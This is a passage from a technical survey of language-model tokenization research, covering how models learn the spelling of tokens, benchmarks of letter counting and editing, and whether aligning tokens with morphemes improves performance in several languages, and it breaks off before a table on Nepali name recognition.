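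Sato and Sasano isolated this effect with an artificial tokenizer. Its vocabulary contained every string of one to three letters, with and without a space in front, and they shuffled the order of the merges. On randomized text, the probe reached 62.4% accuracy. When they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which removed the influence of the merges, accuracy fell to 50.1%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the letter's position. For tokens at the start of a word, the probe detected the third letter, next to the following token, with 90.6% accuracy, but did no better than chance on the first letter, next to the space. This may be another reason long tokens are hard, since most of their letters are far from a boundary.

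English spelling provides a second clue. If a tokenizer cuts every word into groups of three letters, "ticket" becomes tic + ket and "locked" becomes loc + ked. Many tokens that begin with k then follow tokens that end in c, because ck is common in the middle of English words. Sato and Sasano trained a model with such a tokenizer, which has no merge rules. The probe reached 80.3% for tokens inside words but only 50.1% for tokens that start words.

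They attribute the whole 30-point gap to spelling constraints, because a token at the start of a word has no earlier letters to restrict it. That explanation is probably too simple, because the letters after such a token depend on it just as much, and whole-word tokens reached 61.2% with no neighbors inside the word. But the high score for later tokens is good evidence that spelling patterns across token boundaries help models learn a token's letters.

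### Clues from meaning and grammar

In sound symbolism, certain letter combinations go with particular meanings. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all involve sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" all involve holding. If such words have similar embeddings, a probe that has learned about "slip" and "slide" may guess the letters of "slope". To measure this, Sato and Sasano never split words with the same letter pair between the training and test data. In the test for "a", for example, all words containing "ma" went into one or the other. Accuracy on whole-word tokens fell from 61.2% to 57.3% when they grouped words by the letter before the "a", and to 57.8% when they grouped them by the letter after it. The drop probably reflects more than sound symbolism, because words that share two letters often share a root, as "play" and "played" do.

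Grammatical endings also help, as Kaushal and Mahowald had suggested. When Sato and Sasano removed inflectional endings such as -s and -ed from the training text, accuracy fell to 58.2%. When they also removed endings such as -ly and -ful, it fell to 57.3%. The paper is inconsistent about which tokenizer these two runs used, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

These four mechanisms may not be the whole explanation. Sato and Sasano could not rule out that their models learned from word lists or spelling lessons in the web text. Their nanoGPT is also tiny, and GPT-J scored 17 points higher on the matched test. Nobody has shown where larger models get the additional information.

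### Giving a model the spelling

Itzhak and Levy tested whether giving a model spelling information directly, instead of leaving it to work out spelling from such indirect evidence, would save training. They trained the model's embeddings to encode spelling before the main training began, but this made almost no difference. After the first 1,000 training steps, its prediction error never differed from an ordinary model's by more than 0.01.

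Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. They made spelling a permanent part of the input by averaging each token's usual embedding with one computed from its bytes. In their largest model, with about 900 million parameters, this lowered the prediction error from 2.912 to 2.897, an improvement they estimate would otherwise take about 8% more computing power. Accuracy in counting how often a letter occurs in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but the model could not reverse a word in any of 100 attempts, with or without the spelling embedding.

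The two results are more similar than they sound, because an improvement of 0.015 is also very small, although the errors come from different prediction tasks. Rabe and colleagues also ran a version that gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. Its error was 2.901, so most of the improvement in prediction did not depend on correct spellings. The improvement in counting is harder to explain without correct spellings.

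### Encoding a letter and using it

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between what probes find in a model and what the model can answer. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models from 2024, with two to nine billion parameters. They asked each model how many times a letter occurs in a word and took its next token as the answer. The right answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, so guessing would score 33%. The models scored close to 33% before instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) and about 40% after it. Most Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time.

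Probes did much better on the same models. They recovered the correct count from the internal state at the end of the word more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words that the model got wrong. The probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues also converted the state at each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. They found that the final layers lowered the probability of the correct count and favored the model's stock answer. In one Qwen model, the last layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30 percentage points.

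They conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The first half of this claim is less certain than the second, because the probes were trained on thousands of labeled words and could have learned to add up the information about letters themselves. The models may have encoded the letters without ever counting them.

### Spelling is easier than editing

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested what models could do with letters when prompted in plain language. The tasks include spelling a word, putting a spelled-out word back together, saying whether a word contains a letter, and editing words letter by letter. Another task is to choose which of two words is closer in spelling to a third, for example whether "glad" or "apply" is closer to "happy". Most tasks have a version with whole words in place of letters, which shows whether the model understands the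 instruction. Each prompt includes four worked examples.

Models from 2024 spelled common words almost perfectly but edited them badly. On *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a follow-up benchmark in eight languages, Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, spelled 99.5% of English words correctly. The table shows its accuracy on the editing tasks. The last column is for English written in Amharic characters, which tokenizers usually split into single bytes.

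| Task | Example | Letters | Whole words | Letters, disguised English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | b after every e: there → thebreb | 13.5 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| Delete | every e: there → thr | 67.5 | 96.5 | 98.9 |
| Replace | e with a: there → thara | 51.4 | 98.5 | 95.5 |
| Swap | t and r: there → rhete | 12.7 | 90.9 | 98.3 |

So the model could follow the instructions, and it could edit letters when the words were disguised. It also did nearly perfectly on real Amharic, which it had seen far less of than English. One explanation is that the tokenizer no longer hid the letters. Edman and colleagues also suggest that models are biased towards producing real words, which "thebreb" is not. In CUTE, for example, a model asked to join the letters c, q, n, r and w sometimes answered "conquer".

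To separate the two explanations, they gave Llama 3.3 ordinary English split into bytes, so that it received every letter and could still recognize the words. It inserted letters correctly only 20.9% of the time, which suggests that visible letters are not enough. But this format was rare in its training data, and the model also failed at nearly all the whole-word editing tasks in it, so the test doesn't show how much of the problem is due to the bias.

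### Letter tasks in 2026

A model can get access to the letters inside a token by spelling the word out. Once it has written s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, each letter is usually a separate token, so it can count the r's in its own text. Models that reason step by step before answering can do this without being told to. Even the models of 2024 could spell common words, so spelling them out first makes it easy to count their letters, which is otherwise hard.

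*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, with and without such reasoning. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for English text when each prompt included four worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-OSS ran only with reasoning.

| Task | Qwen3.6 27B, direct | Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | Gemma 4 31B, direct | Gemma 4 31B, reasoning | GPT-OSS 20B, reasoning |
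|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the word contain this letter? | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| How many letters does it have? | 96.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Is it a palindrome? | 94.2 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 99.8 |
| How many edits turn one word into another? | 32.0 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 44.5 | 86.0 |
| Copy a passage, given its start and end positions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

Models nearly solve the simple tasks, even without reasoning. Reasoning helped less than one might expect, and it made Qwen3.6 worse at recognizing palindromes. The two hard tasks require more than spelling. Finding the smallest number of edits requires comparing many ways of lining up two words, and the last task requires counting through a document of about 2,000 characters, which most people would also get wrong without a tool.

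Tokenization still seems to matter. When the models counted a word's letters directly and without worked examples, accuracy fell from 98% for words of one token to 46% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens are also longer, and the letters in longer words are harder to count regardless of tokenization. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) found that tokenization was only weakly related to counting errors, while word length and the size of the correct count mattered more. For questions about a letter's position, though, they found that models did worse when the letter was inside a long token.

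Larni and colleagues have better evidence. They compared English words with random strings of the same length, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces than the words. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Qwen3.5 9B, for example, gave the right length for 97% of random strings and 79% of English words.

Editing letters may still be harder for subword models than recognizing them. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports CUTE scores for two groups of models, apparently subword models and byte-level models. On letter insertion, one group scored between 17% and 32%, and the other scored above 99%.

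For the large closed models behind the leading chatbots, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models miscounted letters about half the time in 2024, and that the number of r's in "strawberry" became the standard example. By November 2025, Rabe and colleagues had found that the leading chatbots answered that question correctly but still made mistakes on misspelled or invented words. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's, but users soon found that it failed on "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026). In a comparison by the AI vendor Opper, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all found three r's in "strawberry", and Claude spelled out the word to show them.

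Newer models have replaced most of these, so the mistakes may be gone. Rabe and colleagues found signs that developers had trained recent models specifically on this question. If so, a correct answer is weak evidence of how a model handles other words.

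## Do models perform better when tokens match morphemes?

The alignment hypothesis is that models perform better when token boundaries fall on morpheme boundaries. The main argument for it is that when words share a token for a morpheme, as when "dogs" and "cats" both end in the token "s", a model can learn about that morpheme from all of them.

Bostrom and Durrett (2020), in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*, made an early version of this argument and criticized BPE for missing morpheme boundaries. Endings such as -s and -ed are so frequent that BPE tends to merge them with adjacent tokens. In one of their examples, BPE splits "tricycles" into t + ric + y + cles, while Unigram splits it into tri + cycle + s. BPE also produces what they call junk tokens. If three pieces nearly always occur together, BPE has to join two of them first, and that intermediate token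 stays in the vocabulary although it hardly ever occurs alone.

### Scoring the cuts

Researchers usually measure alignment with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, such as the one between k and s in "books". Recall is the share of morpheme boundaries where the tokenizer makes a cut.

| Tokens | Cuts | Correct cuts | Precision | Recall |
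|---|---|---|---|---|
| book + s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| boo + ks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boo + k + s | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b + o + o + k + s | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

A tokenizer can get perfect recall by cutting every word into letters, so recall means little without precision. Arnett and colleagues also describe a stricter version that counts whole tokens instead of cuts. If "books" is split into boo + k + s, only the s matches a morpheme, so precision is 1/3 (one of three tokens) and recall is 1/2 (one of two morphemes). Words the tokenizer keeps whole have no cuts to score, so researchers have to decide whether to skip them or count them as correct.

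Bostrom and Durrett compared how BPE and Unigram split words with a database of English word structure. BPE had a precision of 38.6% and a recall of 12.9%, while Unigram had 62.2% and 20.1%. Recall was low partly because both tokenizers keep many common words whole. They then trained otherwise identical models on Wikipedia with each tokenizer and fine-tuned them on several tasks. In English, the Unigram model scored 1.1 points higher on answering questions about a passage, 1.4 higher on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.2 higher on finding names. In Japanese question answering, the Unigram model gave the exact answer 53.7% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the BPE model.

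The Japanese result is striking but hard to interpret. Written Japanese has no spaces, so the two tokenizers also placed word boundaries differently, and the models learned the task from only about 5,000 examples. Bostrom and Durrett pretrained only one model per tokenizer in each language. Unigram also differs from BPE in other ways, so the improvement may not come from better alignment with morphemes.

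### Compression as a rival explanation

Other researchers think that the number of tokens matters more than whether they match morphemes. A tokenizer that compresses text well uses fewer tokens, so more text fits into the context window and into each training step. In *Unpacking Tokenization*, Goldman, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) regard compression as a crude form of language modeling, since a tokenizer can shorten text only by exploiting which strings are likely. They trained BPE tokenizers on less and less text. The tokenizers compressed worse as a result, and the models that used them performed worse too. The correlation between compression and performance was stronger for generating text than for classifying it, and stronger for small models than for large ones. The results were similar in Turkish.

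But a tokenizer trained on very little text has an odd vocabulary as well as poor compression. In 2024, Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea differently, with PathPiece, a tokenizer they designed to use as few tokens as possible. They found that a low token count did not reliably predict good performance, according to *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (Adkins, Walsh and colleagues, 2026).

A related proposal concerns how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary. Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel*, reasoned that a model can't learn much about tokens it rarely sees. Their measure, Rényi efficiency, is

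H_α / log |V|, where H_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the text, and researchers commonly set α to 2.5. If four tokens each make up a quarter of the text, the efficiency is 1. If one makes up 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.04. The measure correlated well with translation quality in early tests, but Cognetta and colleagues later constructed tokenizers that scored high on it even though models using them translated badly.

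Compression often conflicts with alignment between tokens and morphemes. Adkins and colleagues tested tokenizers on Irish words, giving full marks for separating an ending cleanly and half marks for separating it but splitting it further. On words with only a suffix, Unigram scored 38% with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and 27% with 64,000, while a version of BPE fell from 35% to 11%. Larger vocabularies contain more whole words, so text needs fewer tokens but fewer endings are separated. Unigram aligned best overall but compressed worst. They did not train language models, so their results don't show which property matters more for performance.

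Better compression can also help regardless of word structure, because the same number of training tokens then covers more text. *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) introduced a tokenizer, ToaST, and compared it with others in models of 1.56 billion parameters. ToaST models scored 7.6% higher than BPE models on an average of 22 benchmarks. But all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, which covered about 11% more text for the ToaST models. Unigram compressed text the least, yet its models came first on three of six tasks after fine-tuning.

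Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, point out that comparisons of BPE and Unigram mix up differences in aim and method. BPE merges tokens to minimize their number, while Unigram prunes them to maximize the probability of the text. Yavuz and colleagues therefore built the two missing combinations, merging to maximize probability and pruning to minimize the number of tokens. The table shows their largest English models, which have a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000. Bits per byte is the average surprisal per byte of text, which can be compared fairly across tokenizers, and lower is better. The last column shows results on BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs that test grammar.

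| Aim | Method | Tokens for the test text (millions) | Bits per byte | Grammar pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few tokens | Merging (BPE) | 46.9 | 0.779 | 80.5 |
| Probable text | Merging | 47.1 | 0.780 | 79.9 |
| Few tokens | Pruning | 50.3 | 0.782 | 81.6 |
| Probable text | Pruning (Unigram) | 55.5 | 0.787 | 81.8 |

Merging gave better predictions in nearly every experiment, regardless of its aim. The English models trained on a fixed number of tokens, so the BPE model in the table trained on about 18% more text than the Unigram model. The extra text can't fully explain the result, because merging also gave better predictions when Yavuz and colleagues trained models on a single corpus in five languages.

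Models using Unigram predicted text worst but got the most grammar pairs right. However, the ranking changed with model size, and each grammar score in the table comes from a single training run. Yavuz and colleagues suggest that pruning may suit languages with rich morphology, but their evidence is thin. In Turkish, one pruning method, Unigram, had the highest grammar score (89.7%), and the other had the lowest (85.3%).

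### Seventy languages

Arnett and colleagues ran the broadest test of the alignment hypothesis, extending a measure called MorphScore to 70 languages. They took words from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts that linguists have annotated for grammar, and compared each word with its dictionary form. The part the two forms share is the stem, so "launched" divides into the stem "launch" and the ending "ed". They then scored the tokenizers of five model families: BLOOM, XGLM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Precision was low for all five, from 0.11 for BLOOM to 0.23 for XGLM. Recall ranged from 0.33 for BLOOM to 0.56 for Llama 2.

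Arnett and colleagues compared these scores with published results on seven tasks, including identifying the topic of a sentence, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the verb form that agrees with the subject. Larger models and models trained on more text in a language perform better, so they used a mixed-effects regression to account for both factors. The regression also gave each task its own baseline, because some tasks are harder than others. They then checked whether adding alignment improved the fit.

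Adding recall improved the fit, but adding precision did not. The R² was only 0.024 with recall and 0.005 with precision. Models also did slightly worse in languages where their tokenizer matched morphemes better.

Cutting words into too many pieces may well account for much of the negative relationship, which therefore doesn't show that good alignment does harm. The Llama tokenizers cut words in several non-Latin scripts into single characters or bytes, which produces high recall by accident. They do this mostly in languages that their training text covered poorly, and models tend to do badly in those languages anyway. The regression adjusts for each language's share of the training data, but for some models that share is only an outside estimate.

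The models also differ in many ways besides their tokenizers. These other differences affect scores so much that alignment could have a modest effect and still explain very little of the variance.

MorphScore also leaves out the words that are hardest to divide. Arnett and colleagues kept only words that a stem and its affixes spell out exactly. Otherwise their method would have cut the Afrikaans word *is*, a form of *wees* ("to be"), into i + s. This rule excludes irregular forms and almost all the words of Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic, where a change of vowels inside the root can change the meaning, as in Arabic *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kātib* ("writer"). Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai are missing because their words have few affixes. The 70 languages are therefore ones whose words are relatively easy to cut into morphemes.

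### Why models do worse in Turkish than in English

If matching tokens to morphemes helps anywhere, it should help in agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which build long words by adding a separate morpheme for each grammatical feature. Fusional languages, such as Spanish and Russian, tend to pack several features into one ending. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) confirmed that models generally do worse in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones, and tested three possible reasons.

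The first hypothesis was poor alignment. They created the original MorphScore to test this on 11 agglutinative and 11 fusional languages. Contrary to the hypothesis, tokenizers found the morpheme boundary in more words in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%). The scores did not correlate significantly with perplexity.

The second possible explanation was inefficient tokenization. Texts in agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but this did not predict perplexity either. Rényi entropy, which is used to calculate Rényi efficiency, explained a small part of the gap.

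The third explanation, a shortage of training data, fit best. The same content takes up more bytes in some languages than in others, up to about five times as many as in English, partly because UTF-8 uses more bytes for many scripts. A megabyte of text in such a language therefore gives a model less content to learn from than a megabyte of English. Arnett and Bergen then used Goldfish, a set of small models whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text for this difference. Average perplexity was still higher for the agglutinative languages (143.6 against 132.6), but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that differences in data, not word structure, cause the gap.

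*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) disputes this conclusion. The Goldfish models also had different tokenizers, a larger vocabulary and a different set of languages, and only three languages appeared in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. Isolating the effect of the data adjustment would require training pairs of models that differ in nothing else. A p-value of 0.077 is also weak evidence that a difference has disappeared.

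Poelman and colleagues doubt that perplexity can be compared across languages at all. A Spanish question about whether someone plays chess could be translated as "Do you know how to play chess?" or "Can you play chess?" The choice changes the English model's perplexity, and therefore which language appears harder to model.

Poelman and colleagues also criticize the original MorphScore, which checks only the boundary between the stem and its endings. The Turkish word *arabaları* consists of *araba* ("car"), the plural -*lar* and the case ending -*ı*. MorphScore gives full marks to the split araba + ları and none to arabalar + ı, although each split finds one of the two boundaries. When they scored every boundary, using an F1 score that combines precision and recall, neither type of language scored consistently higher. Hungarian scored 56 and Finnish 25, while English scored 40 and Portuguese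 16.

Their explanation is that agglutinative languages give a model more options. In a collection of parliamentary speeches, they counted how many different tokens occur next to a given token inside a word. The average was 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. It seems plausible that having more options makes the next token harder to predict, but they did not test whether their measure predicts how well models perform.

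### Changing only the tokenizer

Training new models that differ only in their tokenizer is more informative than comparing finished ones. In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) did this with 72 small BERT models in Telugu (an agglutinative language), Hindi and English, using 10 million sentences for each language. Some of the tokenizers received text that had first been divided into likely morphemes by another program, such as Morfessor, which finds recurring word parts without human labels. The table gives average scores in Telugu for three vocabulary sizes.

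| Tokenizer | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 50,277 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 66.0 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| BPE | 66.4 | 65.0 | 65.8 |
| BPE after Morfessor | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Unigram | 73.3 | 74.8 | 77.3 |
| Unigram after Morfessor | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 |

Dividing words into likely morphemes before tokenizing improved BPE by about two points. This step helped Unigram slightly with the smallest vocabulary but hurt it with the larger ones. Switching from BPE to Unigram made a much bigger difference of 7 to 12 points.

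Unigram also matches morphemes better than BPE in many languages, so Vemula and colleagues checked whether alignment still mattered after accounting for the type of tokenizer. Alignment did matter for one group of tasks: labeling parts of speech, finding names and working out the grammatical structure of sentences. It made no significant difference for the other tasks, such as judging sentiment. Neither the number of tokens nor Rényi entropy predicted performance on any task.

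This is some of the best evidence that alignment can help, but it comes from only 18 tokenizer settings in Telugu, and Vemula and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. The models are also tiny, with 8.5 million non-embedding parameters. Nobody has explained why Unigram did so much better. Yavuz and colleagues found no comparable gap in their billion-parameter models, where Unigram beat BPE by less than one point on Turkish grammar. Oddly, BPE barely beat single characters in Telugu, so something in the setup may have put it at a disadvantage.

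### Tokens that carry meaning without being morphemes

The alignment hypothesis assumes that a token that isn't a morpheme is of little use. Haslett and Cai (2025) tested this in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* They applied the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to tens of thousands of words in each of 41 languages and compared three kinds of word pairs:

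- pairs that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", which both begin with the GPT-4 token "bat"
- pairs that share a string as long as a typical token, such as "baton" and "glutton"
- random pairs, such as "baton" and "dog"

They measured how close the words in each pair were in meaning with separate word embeddings, which reflect the contexts in which words occur.

Pairs of words that shared a token were closer in meaning than pairs that shared only a string of the same length, and closer than random pairs. For Tagalog words and the GPT-4 tokenizer, the average similarity was 0.201 for a shared token, 0.178 for a shared string and 0.135 for random pairs. In this case, most of the advantage over random pairs came from sharing letters, and the rest came from where BPE split the words.

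Many of the useful tokens did not look like morphemes. Among pairs of words that shared both a token and a morpheme, the token and morpheme had the same form only 42% of the time with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 21% with GPT-2's. For example, the tokenizers split "encodings" into enc + odings and "encodified" into enc + od + ified. Neither split follows morpheme boundaries, but "enc" still links the two words because the tokenizers make the same mistake in both. Pairs that shared a token but no morpheme were also closer in meaning than expected by chance, perhaps because of historical links like the one between "purse" and "bursary". However, Haslett and Cai used Morfessor to find the morphemes, and it may have missed some.

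The benefit depends heavily on the writing system. With GPT-4's tokenizer, shared tokens were more informative than shared strings of equal length only in languages that use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet. Tokens in other scripts were often single bytes. In Arabic, 63% of the words in the sample began with the same byte, so sharing that byte indicates almost nothing about their meaning. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary corrected this problem for most of the languages.

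Haslett and Cai found only weak signs that informative tokens improve a model's answers. GPT-4's scores on a general knowledge test in 26 languages were not significantly related to how informative the tokens were alone. The relationship seemed stronger for languages with little text online, but the ones among them with informative tokens, such as Afrikaans, also tend to resemble English, which could explain their scores equally well.

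If morphemes were the best units for predicting text, models that learn their own tokenization should learn to split words into morphemes. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) reports that the tokens learned by one type, the SSLM, ended up closer to morphemes than BPE tokens in most of the languages tested, while those learned by another, the H-Net, moved away from morphemes in favor of computational efficiency. How a model learns to split text therefore depends on its design as well as on the language.

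### What an average score can miss

Average benchmark scores help in choosing a tokenizer because they show whether it makes a model better overall, but they are poor evidence about whether the model has learned a particular pattern, such as the plural. A model can identify the topic of a sentence without distinguishing its singular nouns from its plural ones.

Suppose that 2% of a benchmark's questions depend on a rare word form, and that better token boundaries raise accuracy on those questions from 60% to 80%. The model would handle word structure much better, but its average score would rise by only 0.4 points. When Yavuz and colleagues trained their smallest models three times with the same tokenizer, the standard deviation of the grammar scores was between 0.4 and 2 points, so a gain of 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

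An average score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the pattern, such as when a tokenizer compresses well and the model processes more text. The Telugu study partly avoided this problem by reporting groups of tasks separately, and alignment mattered for the group that depends most on word forms. Minimal pairs test the pattern more directly, but a model may answer from memory when the words are familiar. The most direct test uses words the model has rarely or never seen, because the alignment hypothesis predicts the largest benefit for them.

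## Can models apply word-building rules to unfamiliar words?

Tokenization should matter most for words that appear rarely or never in a model's training text. Suppose the text contains "zarf" (a holder for a coffee cup) a dozen times but never "zarfs". If the tokenizer splits the plural into zarf + s, both tokens appeared in training, and the second followed thousands of other nouns. If it splits the plural into zar + fs, nothing in the input links the word to "zarf" or to other plurals.

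The best-known test with invented words is the wug test, which Jean Berko Gleason devised in 1958 to find out whether children know the rules for plurals and past tenses. Invented words usually resemble real ones, which can make the test easier than it looks. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a wug test in four languages in which each invented word was a real word with its first consonant changed, so a model could get the ending right by copying it from the original. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses a stricter version, which tests the choice between "a" and "an" with an artificial token that has no spelling.

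### Familiar plurals with unfamiliar splits

Another approach is to take a word the model knows and split it in a new way. *Different Tokenization Schemes Lead to Comparable Performance in Spanish Number Agreement* (Arnett, Rivière et al., 2024) did this with BETO, a Spanish version of BERT with 110 million parameters. Spanish nouns form the plural with -s after a vowel and usually -es after a consonant, and the article must agree with the noun in number, as in *la mujer* ("the woman") and *las mujeres*. The researchers hid the article and checked whether BETO gave the plural form a higher probability than the singular.

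BETO's tokenizer keeps some plurals whole, splits others before the plural ending and splits the rest elsewhere. The researchers also forced a split before the ending in words that the tokenizer doesn't normally split there. For example, they split *mujeres* into mujer + es, and changed *patronos* ("employers") from patr + onos to patr + ono + s. BETO had not been trained on these words in this form.

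| Normal treatment of the plural | Words | Correct with normal tokens | Correct with forced split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, as in mujeres | 1,247 | 98% | 97% |
| Split before the ending, as in naranja + s | 508 | 97% | (already split there) |
| Split elsewhere, as in neuro + nas | 627 | 98% | 96% |

The 97% for words like mujer + es is the most informative result, because BETO could not have memorized these sequences and must have learned something general about the plural ending. Familiar tokens still worked slightly better. The average log-odds for the plural article were 3.95 with normal tokens and 3.38 with forced splits, or about 52 to 1 and 29 to 1 if the logarithms are natural.

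Arnett and colleagues then examined BETO's internal states with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction along which groups of points differ most. They computed this direction for singular nouns and whole-word plurals. All the other plurals, including those with forced splits, fell with the whole-word plurals along it, but along other directions the plurals separated according to how they had been split. BETO's internal states therefore contain information about both whether a noun is plural and, to some extent, which tokens it came from.

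The study's main weakness is that the task was too easy. Nearly every answer was correct, so a real advantage for one kind of split would have been hard to detect. Even a bad split may leave a useful clue, such as -nas, which ends many Spanish plurals. Models also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar splits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models are surprisingly robust to them, but *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that robustness varies widely between languages, models and tasks.

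### Which word is not like the others?

In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) found clearer effects of misleading tokens. He gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups of five words in 12 European languages and asked which word was not like the other four. Four of the words always shared a suffix that was also their last token, and he varied the fifth. In one English group, "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" all end in the GPT-4 token "ing", but the last token of "whimpering" is "pering". The table shows how often the models chose the fifth word. Guessing would select it 20% of the time.

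| The fifth word has | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same suffix and the same last token | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% |
| the same suffix but a different last token | 34% | 34% | 26% |
| a different suffix and a different last token | over 90% | over 90% | about 60% |

The token's effect was statistically significant in English for all three models, but for Llama 3.1 it was not significant in five of the other languages.

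Haslett concludes that badly placed token boundaries corrupt how models categorize words, but that seems too strong for the European languages. When all five words have the same suffix, the question has no right answer, so a model has to choose based on some minor difference, such as the last token. A real difference in suffix had a much larger effect than a difference in the last token.

His experiments with Chinese are more convincing because they include questions with right answers. Most Chinese characters contain a component, called a semantic radical, that often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, both contain the grass radical. A model receives no picture of the character, but UTF-8 encodes most characters as three bytes, in an order that roughly follows their radicals. Characters with the same first two bytes share a radical about 84% of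 the time, compared with 2% for random pairs. So when a tokenizer splits a character, the first token is a good but imperfect clue to the radical.

Haslett asked the models whether two characters had the same radical. He chose pairs to separate the effect of sharing a radical from that of sharing a first token, and adjusted for similarity in meaning. The table shows how many percentage points a shared radical and a shared first token each added to the chance of a "yes".

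| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a radical | 57 | 37 | 19 |
| Sharing a first token | 22 | 54 | 43 |

For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, sharing a token mattered more than sharing a radical. GPT-4o's tokenizer gives the same first token to 骆 ("camel") and 骶 ("tailbone"), although 骆 contains the horse radical and 骶 contains the bone radical. Both models' tokenizers keep most common characters whole, so their results come mainly from rare characters. Sharing a token also raised the models' ratings of how similar two characters were in meaning by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale, even though this question did not mention radicals.

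Larger tokens did not solve the problem. When two characters shared a radical, GPT-4 gave "yes" an average probability of 99% if each character was three tokens, one per byte, but only 22% if each was a single token. The probability was lower for single-token characters even though they are more common, which gave GPT-4 more opportunity to learn about them. But three-token characters with the same radical nearly always begin with the same byte, so GPT-4 may have used that shared byte to answer without having learned the radicals.

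The Spanish and Chinese results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Choosing an article depends on one property of the noun, its number, and BETO was trained on such choices throughout, so it could learn to use number and ignore how the noun was split into tokens. A similarity judgment can draw on anything in the model's internal states, and in BETO those also differed by split. Nobody has checked whether the same explanation holds inside the models Haslett tested. He also presented words in isolation, and he expects misleading tokens to matter less in full sentences, where other words help establish the meaning.

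### Unseen names in Nepali

Both studies used models that were already trained. In *Preserving Morphemes*, Shrestha and Pradhan (2026) trained new ones in Nepali, which attaches case endings to nouns. The word *sarkār* ("government") also appears as *sarkārle*, *sarkārko* and *sarkārmā*, and BPE may give each form its own token. They wrote a program, Papaya, that uses a published grammar's rules to separate stems from endings before BPE begins. They trained small models (17 million parameters, with a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens) on the same 400,000 documents with and without Papaya.

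They compared the models in bits per byte, the average surprisal per byte of text. A four-character word in Devanagari, the script used for Nepali, takes 12 bytes. If its total surprisal is 6 bits, it averages 0.5 bits per byte whether the tokenizer makes it one token or three. An average per token would favor tokenizers that split text into many easily predicted pieces.

Papaya lowered bits per byte from 0.497 to 0.481, a 3.3% improvement. But it also split the same documents into more tokens, so the model took 16% more optimizer steps (updates to its internal numbers). When Shrestha and Pradhan gave the plain BPE model the same number of steps by repeating some of the documents, the improvement shrank to 1.1%, so about two thirds of the apparent benefit came from extra training. Morfessor, which needs no grammar, did just as well as Papaya when trained for the same number of steps.

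The researchers then fine-tuned the models to find names in sentences. The last two columns of the table give F1 scores, first for all names and then for names containing a word absent from the fine-tuning data.

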